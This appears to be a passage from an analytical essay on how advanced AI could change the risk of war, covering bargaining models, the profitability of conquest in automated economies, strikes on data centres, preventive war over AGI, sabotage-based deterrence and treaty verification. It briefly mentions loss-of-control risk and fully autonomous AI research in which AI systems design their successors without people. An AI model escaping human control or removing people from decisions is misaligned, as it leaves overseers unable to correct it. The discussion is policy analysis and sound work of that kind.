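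Weisiger concludes that leaders who shared his view would have little reason to attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI. On this view, military AI would be politically destabilising only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. O'Hanlon's history suggests that some leaders will believe such claims.

### Six ways AI could cause a war

Four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examine possible causes of an AI-related war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article they wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The table lists the six pathways, as summarised in RAND's *Will AI cause war?*, and what each would change in the bargaining model.

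| Pathway | How it could lead to war | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | Military or economic gains persuade leaders that aggression now offers new opportunities | The chance of winning |
| Preventive war | Leaders attack before a rival can make such gains | The expected chance of winning later |
| Cheaper aggression | Lower human and material costs make leaders less reluctant to fight | The cost of war |
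| Social upheaval | Leaders use a foreign conflict to deflect anger at home | Leaders' personal gain from war |
| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Beliefs about the other side's aims |
| Distorted decisions | AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Estimates of the odds and costs |

The four researchers think these pathways are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because past restraints on governments still exist. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis rather than escalate it, and nuclear weapons deter aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further.

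Those restraints protect against some pathways better than others. Human oversight can stop a machine from firing by mistake, but bad advice affects the people doing the overseeing. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, flooding them with information and speeding up escalation.

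A reported incident in the spring of 2026 shows how this might happen. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a CNN report that the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the error "almost started a war". The two countries did not fight, so the case also fits the RAND researchers' view that crises usually stop short of war.

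In their article, the researchers describe decisions to start wars as "fundamentally about politics, not technology". AI Frontiers takes a similar view of nuclear war. But politics and technology are harder to separate when technology changes what politicians believe. Horowitz thinks psychology and organisational behaviour will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology itself will. On that view, a system could be dangerous because of how much a president trusted it, even if it never controlled a weapon.

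Alex de Waal, in the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, accepts that the researchers may be right about politics but replies that any risk above zero is cause for alarm. Small risks can also add up. If each of the six pathways added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a major war, together they would create a risk of about 14 per cent over 25 years.

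Nobody has good data for estimating how advanced AI would change the likelihood of war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that researchers have explored the claim that AI is destabilising only through literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. The view that AI would make war less likely has a similar weakness, because it relies on restraints that developed before governments had advanced AI.

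### Where the disagreements lie

Doubts about AI's military value weaken the arguments that AI will bring peace as well as the arguments that it will bring war. If armies quickly find an answer to every new weapon, a lead in AI will give governments less reason to attack, but AI won't give defenders a lasting advantage either. If even a perfect intelligence cannot be sure of winning, AI forecasts will not settle every disagreement about the odds. Weisiger does expect AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to break, which supports the case for peace. His doubts matter less to the arguments about abundance and trade, which don't depend mainly on how useful AI is in war.

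O'Hanlon and Weisiger agree that AI would probably not make victory easy. The fearful and reassuring views differ on whether leaders would understand this before they started a war. Researchers could look for the answer in war plans and in what governments tell each other during crises. Gartzke's argument raises the separate question of whether leaders who use robots to save soldiers' lives would expect the enemy to strike their cities instead.

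Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also disagree about whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive weapons. The risk of war also depends on whether a conqueror could profit from an automated economy, and on whether rivals could keep an agreement while AI rapidly changed their relative strength. The danger from bad advice depends on what AI systems recommend in a crisis and how readily leaders follow those recommendations.

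## Whether AI would make conquest profitable again

For most of history, an army that captured farmland also captured most of the wealth it produced. According to the usual explanation, conquest lost its appeal when wealth came to depend less on land and more on skilled people and the networks of firms that employ them. Engineers under occupation can resist, emigrate or work badly, and owners can move money abroad before an army arrives. When Iraqi forces searched the bank computers of Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred abroad electronically. If machines did the engineers' work, a conqueror might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

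### What occupiers took from industrial countries

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, disputed the idea that national resistance makes an industrial country worthless to an invader. He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that invaders who were ruthless enough could suppress opposition and make people work for them. Belgium in the First World War and the Ruhr at first brought in little, which he attributed to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. He estimated that a conquered country adds half as much to the conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally would, and he considered this estimate cautious.

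Liberman thought modernisation made exploitation easier. A rich country has more to take, and an occupier can force people who no longer grow their own food to work or starve. But his results cover only the income from territory an invader already holds. He left out the cost of winning it and any punishment by other states, and he accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable with these included.

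The political scientist Stephen Brooks agrees that resistance does not always make occupation unprofitable. But in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) he argues that Liberman's choice of cases makes occupation look too easy. A country appears in Liberman's study only if an invader defeated it and controlled it well enough to start extracting wealth. France fell quickly in 1940 and proved fairly easy to occupy. Britain, which Germany never conquered, would probably have resisted much harder.

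The Soviet empire is the only case from after 1945, and Brooks considers it the weakest case. He cites a RAND estimate that the empire cost the Soviet Union as much as 3 per cent of its national product in 1980, and that nearly two-thirds of this spending was in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion. Liberman argued that the allies' own military spending outweighed these subsidies, but Soviet leaders could not be sure that the Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian armies would fight for them.

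### Why advanced economies may be harder to exploit

Brooks's main argument would hold even if nobody resisted. New products need investors willing to take risks, and investors avoid places where the ruler may confiscate profits. No parliament or election in the occupied country can hold a conqueror to a promise of restraint. The conqueror also has to supervise its new subjects, which is harder when they work with their minds. An overseer can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether a silent programmer is idle or solving a problem. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation, so the losses grow over the years.

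Stephen Van Evera argued that police control alone would ruin an economy that depended on computers, photocopiers and foreign contacts, because an occupier would have to ban them. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and databases also help the police. Brooks found this reply persuasive, and AI that can read every message makes it stronger.

Companies have also spread production across borders. If a car's engine comes from one country, its body from another and its transmission from a third, an army that invades the third country captures only a transmission factory. The invader would have to buy or build the other parts, while carmakers abroad would look for a safer supplier. Firms in different countries also develop technology together, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did with a new chip in 1992, so an invader may capture only part of a technology. Companies can also buy foreign businesses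 that their government might otherwise seize, and by 1989 American corporations owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest companies.

Brooks does not consider any of these points decisive alone, and he applies them only to the most advanced economies. He acknowledges that too few such countries have been conquered since 1945 for a strong test.

### States that depend on land

Because there are few conquests to study, researchers can instead compare how states earn their money with what they fight over. In *Productive Pacifists*, Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) measured how much states depended on land rents, the income from controlling territory, over 200 years. In 160 regression models, which controlled for other influences in different ways, states that depended more on land rents competed more for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. The share of land-dependent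 states has fallen, which could help explain why large conquests became rarer.

The 160 models draw on overlapping data, so they are not 160 independent tests. Causation could also run the other way if states that conquer territory come to depend on that territory. Still, the finding fits Brooks's argument and covers far more history than the few occupations he studied.

States whose income comes from production are not necessarily peaceful. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, found that states less dependent on land rents were less likely to fight over territory but sent their forces farther from home. They argue that these states care more about access to distant markets. An AI power with no interest in its neighbour's farmland might still use its navy to secure minerals on another continent.

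Changes in production do not fully explain why powerful countries stopped conquering weak states whose wealth was easy to extract. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) look instead at the conqueror's productivity. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to win a given war, but it loses more output for each one it diverts from the economy. Suppose an invasion takes 100 robots that would each make goods worth 10 at home, so the country forgoes goods worth 1,000. If better AI makes robots ten times as productive in factories but only five times as effective in battle, the invasion takes 20 robots that would each have made goods worth 100, and the country forgoes goods worth 2,000. AI therefore reduces this loss only if it improves armies more than factories.

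The legal norm against conquest is a rival explanation that could account for why even easy conquests became rare. Governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force against another state's territory. Governments have since usually refused to recognise conquests, which makes it harder for a conqueror to sell what it has taken or attract investment. The norm explains less well why some states competed for territory more than others under the same law. If the norm is the main restraint on conquest, automation would matter less, at least while powerful states were willing to punish violations.

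### How automation changes the calculation

The LessWrong essay that answered Garett Jones argues that AGI would reverse the shift of wealth from land to people. Once an AI system can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the system costs to run. Wages would fall to that level, and people would live mainly on income from property, and stealing property is much easier than controlling a population.

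The essay's example is an American invasion of Mexico. The United States could probably win such a war today, but Mexico's land and buildings would not be worth the cost of controlling the population or losing its work. After AGI, the United States could kill the Mexicans and replace them with copies of its own AI systems. It would keep the minerals and energy and lose little trade, because the copies would produce what the Mexicans had produced.

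A government that thought only about profit would take the value it could seize and subtract the costs of fighting, of holding the territory, of wartime damage, and of sanctions or retaliation. The table does this for an imaginary country. The amounts are illustrative percentages of what the country would have produced over the next ten years without a war.

Suppose workers earn 60% of income today, and the owners of land, energy, minerals and machines earn 40%. After automation, workers earn 20% and owners 80%. If a conqueror can take a quarter of workers' income and three-quarters of owners' income, the share of total income it can seize rises from 45% to 65%.

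| | Today | Automated economy, captured mostly intact | Automated economy, mostly disabled by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value seized | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Damage | −9 | −13 | −52 |
| Fighting | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Holding the territory | −15 | −3 | −3 |
| Sanctions and retaliation | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Profit or loss | −19 | +19 | −20 |

The cost of holding the territory falls most sharply, because robots do the policing. Suppose the country has 20 million people and produces $400 billion a year, and the occupier needs 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At $150,000 a year each, the 400,000 people required would cost $60 billion a year, or 15 per cent of the country's output. If a robot could do one person's work for $30,000 a year, the cost would fall to 3 per cent.

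Strikes would lose most of their force, because an occupier whose machines do the work does not need the strikers. Sabotage would still do damage, since one person with a rifle can disable a transformer, and rebels might learn to jam or take over the robots. The inhabitants would also be in greater danger, because this occupier, unlike the conquerors in Liberman's study, would not need them alive and working.

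The cost of fighting is harder to predict. It halves in the table because the attacker has better machines, but two powers with similar robots might fight a long and expensive war. With the other figures unchanged, the attacker in the middle column would lose money if fighting cost more than 29. Sanctions might matter less to a country that made almost everything at home, and halving their cost would raise the profit from 19 to 29.

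Nuclear retaliation would outweigh any of these gains, so the most likely victims are countries rich in energy or minerals that have neither nuclear weapons nor a committed ally. Two powers could go to war if both wanted to conquer the same country.

Automation would also weaken some of the obstacles that Brooks describes. A conqueror that ran its own AI systems would not need to motivate resentful engineers or monitor whether they were putting in real mental effort. If robots led companies to move production home from abroad, an invader could capture a whole production chain in one country. Advanced chips would remain an exception as long as only a few companies could make them.

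### Data centres as prizes and targets

The most obvious prizes in an AI economy are its data centres, which house the chips that AI systems run on. The 2026 war with Iran showed how easily an enemy can disable them. In early March, Iranian drones hit several Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

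Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had also destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

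Iran said it was punishing Amazon for supporting the American military. It was not trying to capture the buildings, so the strikes do not show how much an invader could take intact. But a government about to lose its data centres could disable them more thoroughly than a few drones did, by wrecking the chips, cooling and power supply before its troops left.

Much of a data centre's value can also move elsewhere. Most of the AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI model is a file, so its owner can send a copy abroad and delete the original, much as Kuwait's banks moved their deposits. A rival that wanted the model might do better to steal it over a network than to invade.

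Captured chips would be useful to a conqueror that already had its own AI models, because it could run those models without the data center's former staff. But chips become outdated quickly. If they lost half their value every two years, a two-year war would halve the value of the captured chips even if none were damaged. The conqueror would then need replacements from the few companies that make them, which might refuse to sell.

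The strikes may already be discouraging investment in exposed places, which would be consistent with Brooks's argument about risk. The Emirati and American governments had announced that OpenAI would be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi and might eventually take a fifth of its capacity. By mid-September OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The company gave no reason, so the war may not be the cause.

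Mines, dams and farmland make better prizes than data centres. A retreating army can flood a mine or wreck its machinery, but the ore remains. The last column of the table therefore fits a country full of data centres better than one that depends on mining copper or lithium.

### Building instead of seizing

Going to war to capture data centres makes economic sense only if it costs less than building them. According to Haranas, Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and plans to spend $6 billion on its third data-centre campus in Louisiana. An army that captured ten such campuses undamaged would gain about $60 billion in assets, equal to about 100 days of Amazon's capital spending.

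The same comparison makes the profit of 19 in the table look less attractive. The conqueror loses 33 to fighting, policing and sanctions, and gains 52 after allowing for damage. If the costs came at the start of the decade and the gains at the end, investing the 33 at home would earn more at any return above about 4.7 per cent a year. Returns could be far higher than that in an economy growing rapidly because of AI.

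Investment at home works less well for resources that nobody can manufacture. Suppose robots and chips become so cheap that a country's output depends almost entirely on its energy and minerals. Once the country has developed its best sites, each further investment adds less, and foreign territory becomes more tempting. This is the strongest version of the essay's argument, because it does not depend on data centres surviving a war.

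Even then, a government could usually buy minerals abroad, as most now buy oil. Conquest would become more attractive if the owners refused to sell or if a rival bought everything first. According to the essay, the sea floor would also become a valuable place to build, because it has geothermal energy, rich ores and plenty of cooling water. Much of it lies outside any state's territory, so powers could expand there without invading anyone, though they might fight over who got which part.

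### Signs that conquest is becoming more profitable

If the essay is right, workers' share of income should fall before conquest becomes profitable. In the United States, that share is already at its lowest since records began in 1947. It was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026), down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

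Most of this decline came before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. For most of the time since 2010, then, the share was already at least 6.9 points below its 2000 level, out of a total fall of 11.1 points. AI may have contributed to the recent fall, but it is impossible to tell how much from this figure alone.

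A fall in labour's share of income also does not mean that more income goes to assets an invader could seize. The income may instead go to companies that profit from patents, brands or software, and those profits could vanish or move abroad after a conquest. Labour's share would fall by the same amount whether 10 percentage points of national income moved from wages to software profits or to mine owners, but only the shift to mines would give an invader more to gain. Markowitz and colleagues' land-rent measure would be more informative. If land rents rose in rapidly automating countries and more territorial disputes followed, that would be good evidence for the essay's argument.

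Another indicator is the price of existing mines and power stations compared with the cost of building new ones. If existing ones sold for much more, good sites would be scarce and seizure would look more attractive. If the difference stayed small, governments could build their own instead. Researchers could also study what happens when workers leave an automated region because of a flood, an epidemic or a war. A region that kept producing at 90 per cent of its normal output would be much more valuable to a conqueror than one that stopped within a week.

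Even if conquest became profitable, the target could make concessions instead of fighting. In the middle column of the table, where the attacker expects to gain 19, the target could offer mining rights worth 20. But this would create a commitment problem, because the attacker could use the rights to grow stronger and then demand more.

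## Whether agreements can hold while AI shifts the balance of power

Powers negotiating over advanced AI could face the same commitment problem as a country that buys off an attacker with mining rights, because the side that expects to lead will be able to demand more once it does. Powell shows how large a shift in power has to be before no agreement can prevent a war.

### A shift too large to bargain over

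Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize that yields 100 a year for five years. A war would cost each side a one-time 10 and give the winner all the remaining yield. B would win a war today with probability 0.4, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to B. Both governments know all these figures.

They also know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. Four years of the prize will then remain, worth 400, and A could get 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 by fighting. A will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 50. Even if A gives B the entire first year's yield, B gets at most 150 from peace, so B attacks now.

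Both sides lose by this. War is worth 290 to A, but A would keep 300 if it could credibly promise B 200 over the five years. After the first year, though, A would still owe B half of that money and would have no reason to pay. Better information would not help, because neither government is mistaken about anything. A better negotiator would not help either, because B objects to A's future incentives, which no wording can change.

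The table shows how the result depends on the size of the shift.

| A's chance of winning next year | Most that peace can give B | What war now gives B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 270 | 190 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 | 230 | 190 | Peace is possible |
| 0.8 | 190 | 190 | B is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 150 | 190 | B attacks |

If A's chance of winning instead rose to 0.9 in three yearly steps of 0.1, A could give B enough of each year's yield to make waiting better for B than war. B would collect most of its share early and very little at the end.

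Powell finds a similar pattern when the thing in dispute is a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side can keep giving way without a war. In a version of the model where war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to move the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. Selling a rival another shipment of chips would probably not shift the odds that much, but giving it a system that could automate weapons research might.

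War can also become attractive when the balance of power is steady but expensive to maintain. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and share the prize, so that each expects 250 from peace and 240 from war. If each has to spend 5 a year on arms to deter the other, peace is worth only 225, and both would rather fight and be rid of the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, though he never started that war. Unlike spending on missiles, spending on AI brings commercial returns, so an AI race may be easier to sustain.

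### Preventive war over advanced AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether developing AGI could produce a shift of this kind. Their framework has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a later conflict seems (quoted from the RAND version in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, even if it never attacks.

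The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect both to come quickly and last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash think that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The five-year example points the same way, although the state without AGI has more to fear. Suppose A already has the monopoly and would win with probability 0.9 today, but B will catch up next year and cut A's chance to 0.6. War now is worth 440 to A. Peace can give A at most 350, because B could get 150 of the remaining 400 by fighting later. A therefore gains at least 90 by attacking, compared with the 40 that B gained by attacking to stop A's rise.

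*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the same temptation to attack before rivals catch up. In the example, the temptation disappears if war would do 100 or more in damage to A, so a state would not be tempted to attack a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### What leaders believe about AGI

B's decision depends on what it expects, even if it is wrong. Suppose B is unsure whether A's chance will jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.6. Peace can give B 150 if the chance jumps and 270 if it stays, so B attacks only if it thinks the jump is more than two-thirds likely. A false belief above that level would cause an unnecessary war.

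Informed people disagree about how likely superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is to give one country a decisive advantage over all others. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a country that developed it alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because so many of the imagined weapons would fail against a nuclear power. The difference is large enough to affect the decision in the example, where a government that agreed with Delaney might attack and one that agreed with the reader would not.

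Clark argues that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become may make leaders more willing to attack, but that keeping leaders ignorant is hardly safe either. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI would do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to make large claims.

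Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack at all. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal or copy the results, expecting to put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, bombing an American data centre would destroy something China hoped to benefit from.

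### Sabotage as a deterrent

A preventive attack can fall short of war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that powers should deter each other's attempts at AI dominance with threats of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a model's training to striking a data centre with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, since no government could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. They want to make those threats more predictable by having states discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, start with mild interference, and build up inspections over time. The clearest limit they propose is on fully autonomous AI research, in which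 a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without people.

The threat here is that the project will fail, whereas in nuclear deterrence it is punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think this threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

Sabotage can replace war only if it is reliable. In the five-year example, suppose sabotage costs B nothing. If it works, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and B can expect 40 per cent of the prize, worth 200. If it fails and B finds out too late, B gets at most 150. B would prefer sabotage to war only if it thought sabotage had at least an 80 per cent chance of working.

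The threat may not deter A either. David Abecassis and, separately, Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or a rival destroys it. Suppose A has one chance in ten of finishing before B can act. Success would bring A 410 (60 in the first year and 350 afterwards), compared with 300 if it held back. A one-in-ten chance of gaining the extra 110 is worth 11, so A should try unless the attempt itself would lose it more than 11. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push A towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence, but on this account the threat would slow the race without ending it.

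Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know when to strike, because intelligence about a rival's progress is poor and there is no obvious threshold. Abecassis adds that autonomous research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. But AI systems already help to develop their successors, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it hard to tell when humans had stopped making the important decisions.

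Mazarr also points out that the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies entirely on striking first. Powell's analysis supports his worry, because a state that negotiates when it could attack gives its rival the chance to attack instead, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power. If the first state to commit sabotage could cripple its rival's project and save its own, both would be in a hurry to act.

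### Whether protected data centres make attack less likely

Mazarr instead proposes that each power promise not to attack the other's AI projects, while watching them closely, keeping up with them, and making its own society hard to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to invest in resilience, however fast AI progresses. Dispersing and protecting data centres would make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. Mueller notes that most such measures threaten nobody.

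Hendrycks and Khoja object to protection because they fear that rivals would see heavily defended AI projects as a drastic escalation. They also fear that a country such as Russia, with weak AI of its own, might choose outright war once it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. The example suggests that protection helps in some cases and that their fear is justified in others. If A's chance will rise only to 0.7, B has no reason for war, and protection removes the temptation to try sabotage. If it will rise to 0.9, protection removes B's alternative to war, but B still has a motive for it.

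Mazarr thinks the first case is more realistic. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before discoveries become weapons. If he is right, neither side will face a single moment when it must act or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think autonomous research could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. This difference over speed explains much of their disagreement about policy.

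### Signals of restraint

A state that expects to become much stronger could try to convince its rivals that it will not abuse its strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They focus on the threat of "trampling", or using AI to end another country's existence as an independent state.

One method is for a state to set up a penalty for breaking its own promise. In the five-year example, B needs 190 to stay at peace. If A gives it 100 in the first year, A must also promise it 90 of the remaining 400, which leaves 310 for A. Once A is stronger, it could demand 350 instead, so it would gain 40 by breaking its promise. Any penalty above 40 would make the promise believable.

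The first of two difficulties Patell and Guest identify is that the penalty for breaking an agreement has to hurt a country that has become far more powerful. States usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation, and a fine that looks enormous today could be trivial after rapid growth. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the United States gained by it.

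The second difficulty is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more when they can get more. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A's next leader will ignore any penalty and leave B only 50. B would then need a promise of 130 from the remaining 400. A's gain from breaking the promise would rise from 40 to 80, so the penalty would have to double.

Agreements are more likely to hold if rivals are uncertain. A rival government will fear being trampled only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to trample rivals. If the government gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, the overall chance is 12.5 per cent. Convincing it that the last is only 20 per cent likely would cut the overall chance to 5 per cent. A US promise not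 to trample rivals may also need to last only until the rival catches up. Reassurance therefore works best on governments that are worried but not yet convinced, and it should start early.

More ambitious measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option of trampling altogether. One of their many suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how an AI model behaves. Delaney similarly hopes for a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, and for AI lie detectors that could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty.

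A lie detector could reveal only what a leader intends today, and those intentions could change. A model's refusal would last longer, but only if its owner could not retrain it or build another without the restriction. The same is true of conditional commitments between programs.

### What verification would have to achieve

A treaty can work without removing A's future incentives if it stops or slows the shift in power. In the example, A and B could agree to limits that keep A's chance of winning at 0.7 next year. B would not accept these limits on A's promise alone, but it would accept them if inspections could detect cheating before A's chance passed 0.8.

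Computing power is the natural thing to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. Satellites can help estimate their capacity. A treaty could add location verification, which would confirm that chips are where their owners say they are. But Delaney observes that it is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms a data centre is running or what the resulting systems can do.

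Chip monitoring also becomes less useful as software improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by 90% each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. Inspectors who could reliably find a project of the original size might miss the smaller one. A limit on chips would have to fall over time, and would eventually restrict ordinary businesses.

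AI-assisted inspection of data centres could detect violations that satellites cannot. Two governments could jointly build an AI inspector and run it in a sealed computer, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest for AI negotiators, so that it would report only whether a rival had broken the rules.

Both governments would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the monitoring system, and the system's mistakes could be dangerous. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly reports 5 per cent of honest states, and one state in ten is cheating. A report of cheating would then be correct about 68 per cent of the time. B's threshold for attacking in the example was two-thirds, so a report would be just enough to make it attack, and almost a third of these attacks would hit honest states. If a second, fully independent check of the same quality also reported cheating, the figure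 would rise to about 98 per cent. A treaty should therefore require several different kinds of evidence before anyone acts.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this tension in 2020 as a central problem for arms control. In the example, if A refuses inspections, B attacks and A gets 290. If A accepts them, B may learn where A is vulnerable and become stronger. If this raises B's chance of winning next year from 0.4 to more than 0.55, the most A could get from peace falls below 290, and A would rather fight now than accept inspections. Under a workable treaty, B has to learn enough to rule out a rise in A's chance to above 0.8, but not so much that B's own chance rises above 0.55.

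In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" where it is close to impossible to verify an agreement without exposing too much. Civilian and military uses of AI look almost identical, so inspectors have to look very closely. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look exposes a great deal. Nuclear inspections reveal less, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. An equivalent agency for AI would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them.

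*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. It argues that a state project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. That description fits a secret, isolated government laboratory better than it fits companies that use the same data centres, staff and models for research and for paying customers. Governments could bring companies closer to these conditions by requiring the most dangerous research to take place at separate sites.

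Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar approach for weapons, in which an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. They take encouragement from the Cold War, when long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. The two looked alike in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos while the space rockets still launched from above ground. Neither superpower had done this for arms control. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

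The cartel would make ordinary arms control easier but would do little about a sudden jump in power. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, in which case the commitment problem is mild. If one power pulls far ahead, the danger comes from what its general-purpose models can do, so labeling its drones will not reassure anyone.

### Slower or shared development

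An agreement to go slowly would address the cause of the problem, since three small shifts in the example were safe and one large shift was not. States would still have to want such an agreement, and Katzke and Futerman argue that they should, because a race to superintelligence threatens even the winner. The winner could lose control of its own system, or whoever controls that system could take over the government. In their view, each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to do so.

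*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race between the United States and China as a series of games. Root finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the players take account of growing shared risks, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. A government that considers these risks remote has no such reason to slow down.

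Sharing AI technology could keep the balance of power steady as capabilities grow. Mueller mentions joint development and exchanges between American and Chinese firms, but warns that sharing also improves a rival's ability to attack. Some technology already spreads through theft. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which lets capable states steal technology when they fall behind. Better security would keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also make one country's lead larger and longer-lasting. A government that tightens security at its laboratories would do well to offer its rivals some other assurance at the same time.

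### Verification in late 2026 and a test of the claim

Methods for verifying AI agreements are further along than the politics of adopting them, but both are at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that research on verification was early but promising, and that states would not rush to adopt it without a strong reason. By late 2026, the United States and China had no treaty allowing either to inspect the other's AI data centres or models. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, though he would still start with promises. The leading American companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a rival can learn less from public releases than it once could.

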